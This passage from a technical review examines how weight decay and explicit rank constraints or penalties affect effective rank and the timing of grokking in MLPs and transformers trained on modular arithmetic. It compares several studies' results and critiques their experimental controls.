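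| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Onset (95%) | Output count just after onset | Final output count | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 10,100 | 120 | 70 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 4,500 | 120 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 2,300 | 120 | 118 | 116 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 of 5 | – | – | – | 1 |

Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made the network grok in less than a quarter of the training time but left it with a much higher effective rank. The output count was about 120 of 128 just after the onset at all three settings, and the ranks separated only later. These results don't fit the explanation that decay accelerated grokking by lowering the rank of this matrix, because the fastest runs should then have had the lowest rank.

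The late fall probably has the same cause as in the squared-error network. Once a network answers every training example correctly, multiplying its scores by a constant larger than 1 reduces the cross-entropy further, so there is always some gradient toward larger weights. The stronger the decay, the sooner the leading directions stop growing. At a decay of 0.01, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003 also reduced the late fall in effective rank, from 38% to 11%, and delayed the onset from step 10,100 to 27,500.

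At a decay of 0.3 or more, effective rank dropped to 1 and test accuracy stayed at chance. The weights had decayed to almost nothing, so this rank reflects the proportions of a near-zero matrix rather than a low-rank solution. As decay increases, the final rank therefore rises from 71 to 116 and then drops to 1. An experimenter who tested only 0.01 and 0.3 would see the rank fall from 71 to 1 and conclude that decay lowers rank. The same collapse could also contribute to the lowest ranks in the sweeps of Yunis and colleagues, so a low rank at strong decay is informative only alongside the weight norm and accuracy.

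### Free decay and a fixed total norm

Truong found the same upward trend in the embeddings of MLPs trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. With ordinary weight decay, stronger decay always gave a higher final embedding rank (Spearman correlation of 1.0). When Truong instead held the total weight norm fixed during each run, runs with a larger norm always ended with a lower rank (correlation of −1.0 on both tasks).

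One of these correlations is with decay strength and the other is with weight norm, so the results can agree even though Truong describes them as opposite in sign. Stronger decay usually makes the norm smaller. If it did so here, both results would mean that networks with larger weights end with lower-rank embeddings, as expected if the leading directions can grow larger in those networks.

The runs with ordinary decay don't fully support that account. Their final rank and final norm had a correlation of +0.4, but the account requires a negative correlation. Final rank followed decay exactly, so the norm can't have fallen consistently as decay increased. A correlation of +0.4 across a few settings is too weak to establish the opposite trend, but it does mean the total norm alone doesn't explain the final rank. The total covers the whole network, so the embedding's own norm could have behaved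 differently.

The final rank also depends on the length of training. At a decay of 0.5, the embedding's rank fell a second time long after grokking, as the total norm doubled, which suggests that the leading directions were growing. A shorter run would have ended on the plateau before that fall, with a much higher final rank for weak decay, which could have changed the ordering.

A larger fixed norm doesn't produce a lower-rank embedding in every architecture, since the two were not clearly related in Truong's transformers.

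After grokking in Truong's runs with ordinary decay, total norm and embedding rank tended to move together in the transformer without LayerNorm (a correlation of 0.70). This suggests that rank fell mainly because unused directions faded. With LayerNorm, the correlation was −0.80, so rank fell as the weights grew. LayerNorm may therefore change how the embedding loses rank as well as when, though this comparison used few seeds.

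### When decay is needed

In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, weight decay mainly determines how long grokking takes. Xu's smallest three-task transformer took about 157,000 steps to grok at a decay of 0.1 and about 25,000 at 1.0. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained transformers with five decay values from 0 to 2 and four seeds each. Among the runs that grokked, those with stronger decay tended to grok earlier. These results make it more likely that Mehendale and Chopra's transformers with weaker decay would have grokked with longer training.

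Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a 12,000-parameter model on 80% of the addition table modulo 10.

| Weight decay | Share of runs that grokked | Average best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

A coefficient of 1.0, the standard value for transformers on modular addition, was therefore far too strong for this model. The useful range also depends on the optimizer. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that networks grokked only within a narrow range of decay strengths. In its main comparison, a transformer trained with AdamW used a coefficient of 1.0, and an MLP trained with SGD and momentum used 0.0005. Both grokked in all five runs, after average delays of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP.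 The transformer's coefficient was 2,000 times larger, but with the learning rates and momentum included, weight decay shrank its weights only about seven times as fast per step.

Yunis writes in the thesis that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without sufficient weight decay. This matches the transformer runs on 30% of the addition table, where neither occurred within the training budget without decay, but it doesn't hold for every network. The squared-error MLP grokked without decay, and its effective rank fell furthest in that case. In the cross-entropy MLP, stronger decay made grokking happen earlier but kept the final rank high. In the larger image, speech and language networks, decay lowered the rank without any grokking.

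Whether a network needs weight decay to grok probably depends on how much gradient remains after it memorizes its training data. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers memorized almost at once and then had to replace a solution that already gave almost no error. Their squared-error MLP took about 9,100 steps to reach 99% training accuracy and grokked only 3,500 steps later. Its outputs were still far from their targets, so the gradient could keep changing the solution without decay. Even transformers don't always need decay, since one of Power and colleagues' networks eventually generalized without it.

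The effect of weight decay on final rank depends on how the trained network uses the directions in its weights. If the solution needs only a few directions, as in the transformer, decay can remove the rest and lower the rank. If the gradient maintains nearly all of them and larger weights still reduce the error, as in the one-hot MLPs, decay keeps the singular values closer together and the final rank is higher.

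## Experiments that impose or reward low rank

Weight decay changes the size of the weights and the speed of learning as well as the rank, so varying it can't show whether low rank itself helps a network generalize. Some researchers have therefore limited or penalized rank directly. A hard limit prevents a chosen matrix from having high rank at any point in training. A penalty only discourages high rank, so a direction remains if its gradient outweighs the penalty.

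The results conflict. In Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, neither hard limits on rank nor a penalty for high rank made grokking happen earlier, and they call falling rank "a signature of grokking rather than its cause". Four other studies report grokking when they reward low rank, and in one of them it happened 52 times sooner. The studies differ in their controls, in when they start to limit rank or reward low rank, and in how much weight decay the comparison networks had.

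### Why a rank limit needs a factorized control

To limit a matrix W to rank r, an experimenter writes it as a product W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, and trains A and B. Mehendale and Chopra scaled the starting values so that the entries of AB had the same variance as those of an ordinary W.

This rewriting changes training even when r is too large to limit the rank. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared each rank limit with a factorized control, a network with the same product form and r = 128. In their one-hot MLP, the product form alone brought the onset forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667, a factor of 7.5. The factor was 7.2 on multiplication modulo 97 and 8.4 on addition modulo 113.

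Each row of the table covers three seeds. The onsets come from runs logged every 500 steps, so the control's onset appears as 2,000.

| First layer of the MLP | Runs that grokked | Onset (95%) | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 3 of 3 | 12,833 | 105 |
| Product, r = 128 (control) | 3 of 3 | 2,000 | 89 |
| Product, r = 96 | 3 of 3 | 2,167 | 63 |
| Product, r = 64 | 3 of 3 | 2,667 | 46 |
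| Product, r = 32 | 3 of 3 | 4,500 | 30 |
| Product, r = 16 | 0 of 3 | – | 16 |
| Product, r = 8 | 0 of 3 | – | 8 |

Limiting the rank to 32 seems to make grokking almost three times faster than with the ordinary matrix, but grokking takes more than twice as long as with the control.

Mehendale and Chopra explain the speed-up with a proof by Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) that factorizing a linear network acts like an adaptive learning rate combined with momentum. AdamW probably adds a simpler effect. Early in training, it moves each weight by up to about the learning rate per step, whatever the weight's size. When W is the product of A and B with r = 128, each entry of W is a sum of 128 terms that all change at once. If A and B start at the same scale, one step can move an entry of W by about 5 times the learning rate if those changes are unrelated, and by about 60 times if they all have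 the same sign.

With r = 32, the same calculation gives about 3 and 20 times. A tighter limit therefore also makes W change more slowly, and the control doesn't correct for this. Some of the delay in the table could come from smaller steps instead of lower rank. Retuning the learning rate for each r would separate the two effects.

The control also changes the effective rank. Its product started at an effective rank of 93, compared with 115 for the ordinary matrix, and dipped to 77 within a few hundred steps. The effective rank then rose to 106 by the onset, so the early dip is unlikely to explain the fast grokking. Networks with limits of 64 and 32 reached effective ranks of 60.5 and 31.5 at the onset, so they were using almost every available direction. This MLP generalizes with a high-rank first layer, so it makes sense that removing directions slows it down. The transformer is a better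 test because its solution needs only a few directions.

### Rank limits in the transformer

Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix at a time, with five seeds per setting and 25,000 training steps. The trained transformer needs about 13 directions in its MLP input matrix and 8 in its embedding, so rank limits of 16, 24 and 32 are high enough to allow the general solution.

| Matrix in product form | r | Runs that grokked | Average onset of those runs | Average final test accuracy |
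|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100% |
| MLP input | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
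| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

Limiting the rank of the MLP input matrix to 32 barely changed the average onset of grokking, but individual onsets varied so much that the data are also consistent with a speed-up or delay of about 7,000 steps. Five runs per setting are enough to rule out a sevenfold effect like the one in the MLP, but not a moderate one.

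The averages for tighter limits leave out the runs that failed, so they understate how late grokking began. Counting each failed run as an onset at step 25,000 or later raises the average for the MLP input matrix to at least 18,050 at a limit of 24 and at least 19,850 at 16. The failed runs were probably late to grok rather than unable to. Given the average accuracies in the table, the failed run at 24 must have finished at 77% or higher, and the two at 16 must have averaged at least 86%.

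The same correction removes an apparent benefit in the embedding. With a limit of 24, the four runs that grokked did so at step 16,312 on average, compared with 18,050 for the control. Counting the fifth run at step 25,000 raises the five-run average to 18,050, the same as the control's, and the true average could be higher.

Of the 20 runs with a limited embedding, 15 failed to grok, while all five control runs succeeded. If the limits made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200 times. But the control runs took 18,050 steps on average to grok, so a delay of 7,000 steps would push a typical run past the end of training. The experiment therefore shows that limiting the embedding delays grokking, but not that it prevents it.

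It also can't show how the limits compare. One of five runs grokked with a rank limit of 32, and four of five with the stricter limit of 24. If rank alone mattered, the looser limit should have done at least as well. But with so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

The rank-limited matrices and the controls both finished with an effective rank of 8–12. Weight decay on two factors acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, and this penalty is strong at the transformer's decay of 1.0, so the controls reached a low rank without the limits. The limits removed spare directions earlier, while the network was memorizing and starting to form the circles.

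Mehendale and Chopra also suggest that this penalty is why the product form delays the transformer's grokking from step 10,500 to 14,100 or 18,050. If they are right, the controls are themselves evidence that early pressure toward low rank delays grokking. But the product form also changes the step sizes, so the delay can't be attributed to rank alone.

### A nuclear-norm penalty on two different MLPs

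Mehendale and Chopra also trained the one-hot MLP with its ordinary first layer, adding λ times that layer's nuclear norm to the error from the first training step onward. They trained five networks for each value of λ.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Onset (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 12,700 |
| 0.00000001 | 5 of 5 | 12,800 |
| 0.00000003 | 5 of 5 | 12,800 |
| 0.0000001 | 5 of 5 | 16,200 |
| 0.0000003 or more | 0 of 5 | – |

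The penalty is useful only within a narrow range of λ. At λ = 0.0000001, it had cut effective rank to 78.5 by step 11,500, compared with 116 without it, and the network grokked 3,500 steps later. By the end of training, effective rank had risen again to 101. The penalty had removed directions that this network's solution uses, and gradient updates restored many of them.

Notsawo and colleagues' MLP, by contrast, grokked with a nuclear-norm penalty and no weight decay. This may be because it has an embedding. Networks with an embedding end up using fewer frequencies, which gives them a solution that such a penalty favours. But the network also grokked with penalties on the absolute or squared weights, so the experiment doesn't show that low rank in particular helped.

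### The spectral-entropy penalty

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) penalized effective rank in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They added βH to the error, where β = 0.1 and H is the entropy of the normalized singular values. Effective rank is exp(H), so reducing H also reduces effective rank.

This penalty treats large and small singular values differently. Under gradient flow on the penalty alone, a singular value σᵢ with share pᵢ of the total S changes as

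dσᵢ/dt = (β/S)(ln pᵢ + H).

The right side is positive when pᵢ exceeds exp(−H), which is 1 divided by the effective rank. In a matrix with an effective rank of 50, directions that hold more than 2% of the total grow and all others shrink. A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks every direction by the same amount.

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds per task. They trained on 20% of the table for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. Their full method also uses weight decay at the standard value of 1.0 and adds random noise to every weight whenever the network computes an answer. The noise prevents the network from storing information in very fine differences between weights.

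They compared this combination with weight decay alone and with no regularization. The unregularized networks memorized the data but never generalized, and their weights stayed close to full rank. Both groups of regularized networks grokked, and the combination gave the lowest effective rank and the most compressible weights.

DeMoss and colleagues write that their method "causes grokking", and *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* repeats the claim that the entropy penalty induces it. The comparison doesn't support a causal role for the penalty, because the weight decay in the combination was already enough to make these networks grok. The experiment lacks a run with the entropy penalty but without weight decay or noise. It does show that a transformer can generalize under explicit pressure toward low rank.

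### Low-rank decay

Li replaced ordinary weight decay with a rule that subtracts the same amount from every singular value:

W(new) = W − ηλ (‖W‖ / ‖P‖) P.

Here P has the same singular directions as W, but all its singular values equal 1. The factor ‖W‖/‖P‖ gives each subtraction the same norm as a step of ordinary decay with the same λ, so the two differ only in how the subtraction is distributed over the singular values. Computing P exactly at every step would be slow, so Li approximates it with a few matrix multiplications.

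Li tested low-rank decay on the transformer with normalized queries and keys, where ordinary decay had hardly lowered rank. When trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, the network passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps with low-rank decay, while ordinary decay left it below 50%. Low-rank decay reduced the stable rank of the query and key matrices from about 35 to 3 in the first 500 steps. In tests with 30% to 80% of the table and six decay strengths, it led to generalization over a wider range of settings than ordinary decay, especially with 40–60% of the table.

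Low-rank decay can't have directly caused the early fall in rank if Li used the common learning rate of 0.001. At the strongest setting, λ = 0.05, 500 subtractions would remove only about 2.5% of the matrix's norm. Either the learning rate was much higher or the gradient caused most of the fall, for example by enlarging a few leading directions. Stable rank is very sensitive to such growth.

The two arms also differ in which matrices they decay. Low-rank decay acted only on the attention and MLP matrices, while ordinary decay acted on the embedding and unembedding as well. The ordinary decay may also have been too weak for a fair comparison. Li calls the paper a preliminary draft and says that it lacks results over several seeds and doesn't establish a causal link between the fall in rank and generalization.

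### Penalizing spare directions in the activations

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, used a delayed penalty to push hidden-layer activations toward low rank. The method, Geometric Dimensionality Regularization, computes the covariance of each hidden layer's activations and penalizes the sum of all but the d* largest eigenvalues, which is the variance outside the d* strongest directions. In the main experiments, the penalty started at step 2,000 in MLPs and step 1,000 in transformers and grew smoothly to full strength.

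The tasks were addition and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations, with 30% of each task's examples in the training set. A network counted as having grokked only if it answered every training example correctly and kept its test accuracy above 99.9% for 100 steps. The table shows average onsets of grokking for the best settings Kazanskii found.

| Network and task | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Speed-up |
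|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52 times |
| MLP, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39 times |
| MLP, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 times |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

Kazanskii also varied the step at which the penalty started, which gives the best evidence that the penalty itself triggers generalization. When the penalty started at step 16,000 in the addition MLP, all ten networks grokked, on average 9,500 steps later. Without it, the same network usually needed hundreds of thousands of steps.

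But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. The MLPs in the table had a weight decay of 0.1. Raising it to 1.0, with no penalty, reduced the average onset on addition to 27,200 steps, so the penalty's advantage over well-chosen weight decay is about fourfold. Even that may overstate the typical difference, because the five runs had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps, larger than their average, which means that one or two slow runs dominate the average. For example, four onsets near 8,000 steps and one near 106,000 would fit both figures, and the typical run would then be about as fast as with the penalty.

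The searches that found the best settings used the test data because there was no separate validation set. On permutations, many other settings of the MLP penalty gave average onsets between 149,000 and 274,000 steps, and some of their runs never grokked.

It is less clear that the penalty works by lowering dimensionality. On addition, the MLP grokked at about step 7,000 whether d* was 16 or 64, out of 128 directions. Targets of 8 or fewer gave slower and more erratic results. If the benefit came from lower dimensionality, the MLP should have grokked sooner with 16 than with 64. The penalty also depends on the absolute size of the variance, so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations without changing their proportions. Testing a penalty on the total variance, with no exempt directions, would show how much of the benefit comes from shrinking the activations.

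The networks without the penalty give another reason for doubt. Kazanskii reports that the fall in dimensionality always came before grokking. In the baseline MLPs, the participation ratio of the last hidden layer dropped below half its initial value at about step 19,000, but the networks didn't grok until about step 283,000. Halving the dimensionality wasn't enough to make them grok. The ratio fell sharply again near the transition.

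In larger transformers, the penalty gave worse results than no penalty. With d* = 4, the setting that doubled the speed at a width of 32, only two of five networks grokked at a width of 64, compared with all five without the penalty. At a width of 128, only one of five grokked with it. Kazanskii didn't retune the target for these widths. Four directions can hold only two circles, and the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, also 128 wide, used about four circles, so the penalty may have been pushing against the general solution.

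### The argument about cause

| Study | Object under pressure | Start | Weight decay in the comparison | Effect on grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra | One transformer matrix (hard limit) | First step | 1.0 | No clear change, or a delay |
| Mehendale and Chopra | First layer of a one-hot MLP (nuclear norm) | First step | 0.01 | No change, a delay or no learning |
| DeMoss and colleagues | Weight matrices (entropy) | First step | 1.0 | Grokking with or without the penalty |
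| Li | Attention and MLP matrices | First step | At most 0.05 | Earlier |
| Kazanskii | Activations | After 1,000–2,000 steps in most runs | 0.1 in most runs | 1.5 to 52 times earlier |

The clear gains come from studies whose comparison networks had weak weight decay. Kazanskii's results fit this pattern, because the network that gained the least, the permutation transformer, was the only one in the main comparison with a decay of 1.0. When decay is weak, little drives a network away from a memorized solution, so almost any added regularization might help. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that regularization can trigger grokking than that low rank does.

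Mehendale and Chopra's controls are better, and their experiments are evidence against the claim that a network generalizes sooner if it has fewer directions from the start. Their broader conclusion, that falling rank is not a cause, goes beyond that evidence. Yunis proposes that the network memorizes first and that weight decay then moves it toward the general solution by pushing rank down. Limiting rank from the first step doesn't test that sequence. It also restricts the search for the circles, and that search may need more directions than the finished solution does. The factorized MLPs gained effective rank as they learned to generalize, and Fan and colleagues saw the rank of activations rise during the first surge in accuracy on handwritten digits.

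Kazanskii's sweep of starting steps gives some support for delaying the penalty. On addition, the average onset was 21,900 when the penalty began at step 500, 7,000 when it began at step 2,000, and 25,500 when it began at step 16,000. For the division MLP, however, starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave the earliest onsets. Even the earliest start on addition was far better than no penalty, so early pressure isn't necessarily harmful.

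A hard rank limit on one matrix also leaves the others unconstrained, so the network can still memorize through its unembedding and MLP output matrix, which had the highest output counts in the transformers that never generalized. Limiting all the matrices together, at ranks high enough for the general solution, would constrain memorization more.

A direct test of Yunis's account would start with transformers that have just memorized their data and keep the standard weight decay of 1.0. Some would get an added nuclear-norm penalty, and others would get a penalty that shrinks the weights equally fast without changing the proportions of their singular values. If only the nuclear-norm penalty made grokking happen earlier, low rank would be the likely reason. The runs would need to last well beyond 25,000 steps, with more than five seeds for each penalty.

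None of these experiments tests whether the fall in rank is necessary, which would require preventing it. The one-hot MLP shows that a network can generalize at nearly full rank, but nobody has kept the rank of a transformer's weights high during training to see whether it still groks. The activation-mixing experiment in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* had a similar aim, but mixing doesn't act on the spectrum directly.
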